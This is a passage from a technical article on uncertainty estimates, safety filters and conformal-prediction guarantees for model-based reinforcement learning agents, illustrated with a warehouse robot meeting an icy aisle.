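The new margin is negative whenever the uncertainty $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. To calculate $u$, the agent combines the predictions of several networks into one distribution, measures its entropy, and subtracts the networks' average entropy. Noise that every network predicts appears in both terms and largely cancels, so $u$ mostly measures disagreement among the networks. This use of uncertainty resembles MOReL's HALT state, but the filter works while the robot acts.

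Seo and colleagues tested detection in a simple driving task with known dynamics, so they could calculate which states were unsafe. The training data contained no states from the danger zone. UNISafe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 0.94. The variance of the networks' mean predictions scored 0.93, and the largest predicted variance scored 0.83. Raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 lowered UNISafe's balanced accuracy to 0.71, so the choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between the two best measures.

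In a second test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Here the results are task outcomes over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version had the fewest failures, but mainly because the robot often didn't finish the task. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

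UNISafe guards against gaps in the data, but it plans for the expected result of an action, so it doesn't guard against unlucky outcomes. A related method, *StressDream* (2026), searches for such outcomes in a video model. It adjusts the random noise from which the model generates a video to steer the video towards a danger described in words, while keeping the noise statistically typical. If the warehouse robot's video model has learned that wheels sometimes slip, this could find a rare skid without generating thousands of videos. If the model was trained only on dry floors, the search may not find a skid, because it is limited to outcomes that are plausible under the model.

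UNISafe also fails in the aisle that froze overnight. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) reproduced the situation with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in training. UNISafe's uncertainty was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter uses the error that the robot can observe. As each image arrives, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then evaluates the worst state within that radius of the next prediction:

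$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

On the slippery patch, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. The test therefore shows that the method detected the change in dynamics, as well as producing a better result. FFDC also compares imagined images with real ones, but uses the comparison to decide when to replan.

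Cao and Bansal then replayed recordings of a real arm that had spilled a tomato from a dustpan. When conditions matched the training data, their filter and the three they compared it with, including UNISafe, all prevented many of the spills. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many spills as the best of the other three. In simulation with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the robot stalled.

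This kind of filter reacts only after a mistake has begun, so the robot needs enough room to recover. The agent also can't use it to decide which imagined transitions to discard during training, when no new images arrive.

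## Can a stopping rule come with a guarantee?

Stopping rules, penalties and safety filters all turn a measure of doubt into a decision by means of some number, such as a threshold or a penalty weight. Three tests help to tell whether an agent's doubt is principled or just a setting that happened to work:

1. The doubt tracks real error, even in the places that attract a planner.
2. It changes decisions in the right direction.
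3. Someone can set its threshold without already knowing the true environment.

Lu and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement tracked error less closely on HalfCheetah once policies exploited the model. In ELVIS, disagreement among the value functions can make a plan more attractive, when it should make the plan less attractive. Yu and colleagues needed the true environment to choose MOPO's penalty weight.

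A guarantee here is a proof that the model's error stays within a stated bound with a stated probability. Such proofs exist, but they depend on assumptions that a planner tends to violate.

### Calibration and recalibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts the robot's next position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so its 90% interval extends 1.6 centimetres either side of the prediction. If only 70% of real positions fall inside that interval, the model is overconfident.

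Recalibration corrects this with recorded transitions that the model did not train on. For each confidence level, the designer measures how many of the recorded outcomes fell inside the model's interval. If the 99% intervals, 2.6 centimetres either side, contained 90% of the outcomes, the agent uses them as its 90% intervals. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding a calibrated model to existing agents consistently improved planning and exploration. On HalfCheetah, the calibrated agent matched the best performance at the time with half the data.

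This kind of recalibration corrects the size of the uncertainty but doesn't change which predictions rank as more uncertain. Widening every interval by 60% leaves the frozen aisle looking as safe as any other. Calibration also holds only on average. The robot's 90% intervals would be perfectly calibrated if they contained every outcome on dry floor, which makes up nine tenths of the held-out data, and none on the damp patches that make up the rest.

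Theoretical work usually assumes much more. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within a multiple of the predicted standard deviation for all states, actions and times simultaneously, and calls this assumption very common. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) says that obtaining a provably well-calibrated model is an open problem, especially when conditions change, and uses an ordinary ensemble instead.

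MOPO's lower bound depends on the assumption that its error estimate is never too small for any state and action. Infoprop assumes, as Frauenknecht and colleagues state, that the model has negligible bias wherever the agent trusts it. Held-out data can disprove either assumption, but they can't confirm it in places the robot has never been.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction promises less, but the proof needs very few assumptions. It works like this:

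1. Choose a score that is higher when a prediction is worse, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions.
2. Calculate the score for $N$ held-out cases.
3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, $\alpha$, and find the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. Use that score as the error bound for a new case.

With 99 held-out transitions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, so if the 90th smallest error is 1.8 centimetres, that is the robot's bound. The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal curve or the model is poor, though a worse model has a wider bound.

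The score can also be the error divided by the ensemble disagreement. If 90% of held-out errors are at most eight times the disagreement, the bound for a new case is eight times the disagreement on that case. This scales the disagreement to match the size of held-out errors, but the bound would still be too small where the networks share a mistake.

### Covering a whole rollout

Small risks at each step add up over a rollout, as they do with chance constraints. If a bound covers 95% of single steps and misses are independent, it covers all 50 steps of a rollout only about 8% of the time. Misses often cluster, so the true share may be higher, but a guarantee can't rely on that. A union bound, which adds up the chances of a miss at each step, works however the misses are related. Guaranteeing coverage of 95% of 50-step rollouts with this bound requires a miss rate of at most 0.1% per step.

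| Rollout length | Rollouts wholly covered at 95% per step, if misses are independent | Miss rate per step for 95% of rollouts | Fewest held-out cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.05% | 1,999 |

With the fewest possible cases, the bound is the largest error among them, so one freak skid would set it for every step.

Treating each trajectory as a single case avoids this. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a standard method that scores a trajectory by its largest error at any step:

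$$s = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert$$

A bound on this score covers every step at once, and 19 held-out trajectories are enough for 95% coverage. But the bound is equally wide at every step. If the error usually peaks at step 50, the robot has to stay as far from the shelving at step 1 as it does at step 50.

Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, applies conformal prediction directly to the number of steps an agent can trust. The method uses the model's typical one-step error and an estimate of the growth factor $L$ to forecast how the error compounds. The trusted horizon is the largest number of steps for which this forecast stays within a tolerance. For each held-out audit, Wang finds the smallest multiplier on the forecast, at least 1, that would have kept the trusted horizon from exceeding the measured one. The method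 then multiplies the forecast by a high quantile of these multipliers. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, no growth and a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the robot could trust ten steps if the multiplier were 1, or five if it were 2.

The certified horizon did not exceed the measured one in any of Wang's 50 audits, which puts the rate of such failures below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The multiplier was 1 because the forecast was already conservative enough. It was not overly conservative, since the certified horizon was typically two thirds of the measured one. But these horizons ran from one to eight steps, and Wang had first removed audits that failed a stability check. A small, noisy test did not confirm that the certificates help a planner space its subgoals.

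The guarantee also holds only for conditions like those in the audits. Wang calibrated an ordinary model on scenes from one range of orientations and tested it on all of them. The certificate overstated the horizon 40% of the time, and 11% of the time after calibration on four ranges. For a second ordinary model, the certificate never overstated the horizon, but the certified horizons were shorter. A model with rotational symmetry built into its architecture needed calibration on only one range, but the symmetry helps only if the new situation is a rotated version of an old one.

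### Why planning breaks the guarantee

The held-out cases come from the policy that collected the data, while the new cases come from a policy or planner that chose its actions because the model predicted a good outcome, so the two sets are not exchangeable. The robot's 1.8-centimetre bound comes from trips along the aisles, but a planner that has found the icy shortcut will rely on the model's predictions about ice.

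Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how quickly coverage falls when only the mixture of cases changes. They took a released world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image, along with 192 real transitions. They calibrated it on samples that favoured small movements and tested it on samples that favoured large ones, where its errors were larger. The bounds were meant to cover 90% of cases:

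| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary coverage | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting makes each calibration case count in proportion to how much more common it is under the new policy:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

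Here $d$ is how often a policy visits the state. If the new policy visits a stretch of aisle twice as often and is three times as likely to accelerate there, the errors from accelerating on that stretch count six times as much. A classifier trained to distinguish old state-action pairs from new ones can estimate the weights without data on what happened next. Coverage then falls short by at most the total variation distance between the true new mixture and the estimated one.

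A Dyna-style agent has plenty of imagined states to give the classifier, so it could in principle bound the one-step errors in its rollouts this way. But before deployment it has no sample of the states its policy will actually visit, so it can't use the same method to bound the errors there.

The method also assumes that the old data include every kind of case the new policy will meet. On ice the ratio has no finite value, because the old policy never went there. The correct bound is then infinite, and the weighted method does return that if the weight is large enough. With 500 calibration cases of average weight 1 and a 10% miss rate, this happens once the new case's weight passes about 56. But Mittal and Gupta cap the classifier's probabilities at 95%, which limits the weight to 19. With that cap, the robot would get a finite bound for ice, based entirely on data from dry floor. In their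 own experiment, lowering the cap on the weights to 5 reduced coverage under the strongest shift to 83.8%.

Reweighting also assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes. In the aisle that froze overnight, the states and actions are familiar, so the weights are ordinary, but the bound is wrong because the outcomes have changed.

### Choosing a policy with the bounds

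Using the bounds to choose a policy creates another dependence. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that if an agent estimates the risk of every candidate policy and picks the boldest one that looks safe, it favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it means that a bound valid for each candidate separately may not be valid for the one the agent picks.

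Their remedy starts from a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is already acceptable, and limits how far the new policy $\pi$ can depart from it:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid s),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy turns onto the shortcut 1% of the time and the new policy 90%. The robot then turns onto it 9% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 33% with $\beta = 5$. The agent starts with a very cautious $\beta$ and raises it, stopping before the weighted risk estimate, including an allowance for the unseen case, exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's average loss stays within the limit plus a term that grows with how much the choice of $\beta$ depends on any single record.

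In a test on designing molecule-like sequences, more than 80% of an unrestricted policy's proposals soon broke the constraints. Moderate limits controlled the risk and improved the designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. But the method needs a known safe policy, action probabilities that the agent can calculate, and a stable mix of situations. The new policy will never take the shortcut if the safe policy never does. None of the experiments involved imagined rollouts.

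Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle changes of policy by widening the bound instead. In their example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path, but the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives. After each change of plan, they add an allowance to the bound for how far the change could have moved the pedestrian, then collect new trajectories and recalibrate. This gives a guarantee for each round, but it requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react, a safe bound to start from, and new real trajectories in every round, which an offline agent can't get.

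### Adjusting the bound while acting

Online conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability by correcting the bound after each observation:

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[S_k > q_k] - \alpha\big)$$

$S_k$ is the latest error, $q_k$ is the bound and $\eta$ is the step size. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size of 1 centimetre, every miss widens the bound by 0.95 centimetres and every success narrows it by 0.05, so these changes cancel out at one miss in 20. This works for any sequence of bounded errors, even one that an adversary chooses.

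In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend it to multi-step plans. The agent can't score a 25-step bound until 25 steps have passed, so it keeps 25 separate bounds and updates them in turn. They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter in changing wind.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Suppose the robot enters the frozen aisle with a one-step bound of 2 centimetres and its error jumps to 80. With the step size above, the bound would need 83 misses in a row to catch up, and the guarantee would still hold. A larger step size makes the bound react faster but also fluctuate more. Cherenson and Panagou also assume that the unmodelled forces change no faster than a known rate, which the edge of a patch of ice would violate, and that the controller always has a safe action available. A policy that trains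 only on imagined trips can't use the method because it never observes an error.

Other rules calibrate the decision instead of the predicted state. The controller in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) predicts the result of a short series of actions and switches to a fallback if the highest predicted chance of a spill exceeds a threshold. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to stop a robot that seems likely to fail. If attempts are exchangeable, a new attempt that would succeed has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of never triggering a stop. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because a rule that never stopped the robot would also satisfy it.

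A calibration case can also be a whole planning problem. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a guarantee over a distribution of problems with different surroundings and goals, instead of bounding local model errors within one task. This is promising because the errors of the selected plans already reflect the planner's tendency to choose plans that the model is too optimistic about. However, calibration requires executing enough of those plans to measure their errors.

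### Settings that come from the true environment

Offline methods would need their thresholds and weights set before anyone runs the policy. Ni and colleagues say that researchers commonly choose them afterwards, based on performance in the true environment. They tuned NEUBAY this way, choosing the learning rate of the policy's memory and the share of real data in training for each dataset. The stopping threshold comes from the dataset alone, but the evidence for setting it so high is also NEUBAY's score in the true environment.

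The results of Lu and colleagues give an idea of how much this information is worth:

| Choice of settings | Average score on twelve D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| One setting for every dataset | 49.0 |
| The better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| A full search for each dataset | 65.2 |

The settings for both higher scores were chosen using real returns, so 49.0 is the fairest estimate of what an offline agent could expect. Even the setting for that score came from experiments on two of the three robots.

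Offline selection tries to rank the finished policies using only the recorded data. One option is to score each policy in a learned model, preferably a second one fitted to separate data. Ni and colleagues suggest that future work could validate NEUBAY's settings in a similar way, using the distribution of models it has already learned. This would not require the true environment, but it would evaluate each policy with the same ensemble used to train it.

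Importance weighting avoids the model by reweighting the real returns of recorded trips, but each trip's weight is a product of one ratio per step. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 50-step trip gets a weight of 117. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is 0.005. A few trips can therefore determine almost the whole estimate. A third option, a learned value function, avoids multiplying these ratios but brings back bootstrapping errors. Ni and colleagues recommend watching for values far above any possible return, which show that training has gone wrong.

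Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose between two penalty weights. A policy trained with a weight of 5 takes the icy shortcut, and one trained with a weight of 20 takes the dry route. In the model without a penalty, the shortcut scores 87 and the dry route 70, so comparing the policies there selects the one that crosses the ice. The data contains no crossings of the ice, so importance weighting has nothing to reweight, and a value function trained on the same data has no information about the skid. Any of these methods could rank two policies that stay on dry floor, but the most important choice depends on what happens on the ice, which the data doesn't cover.
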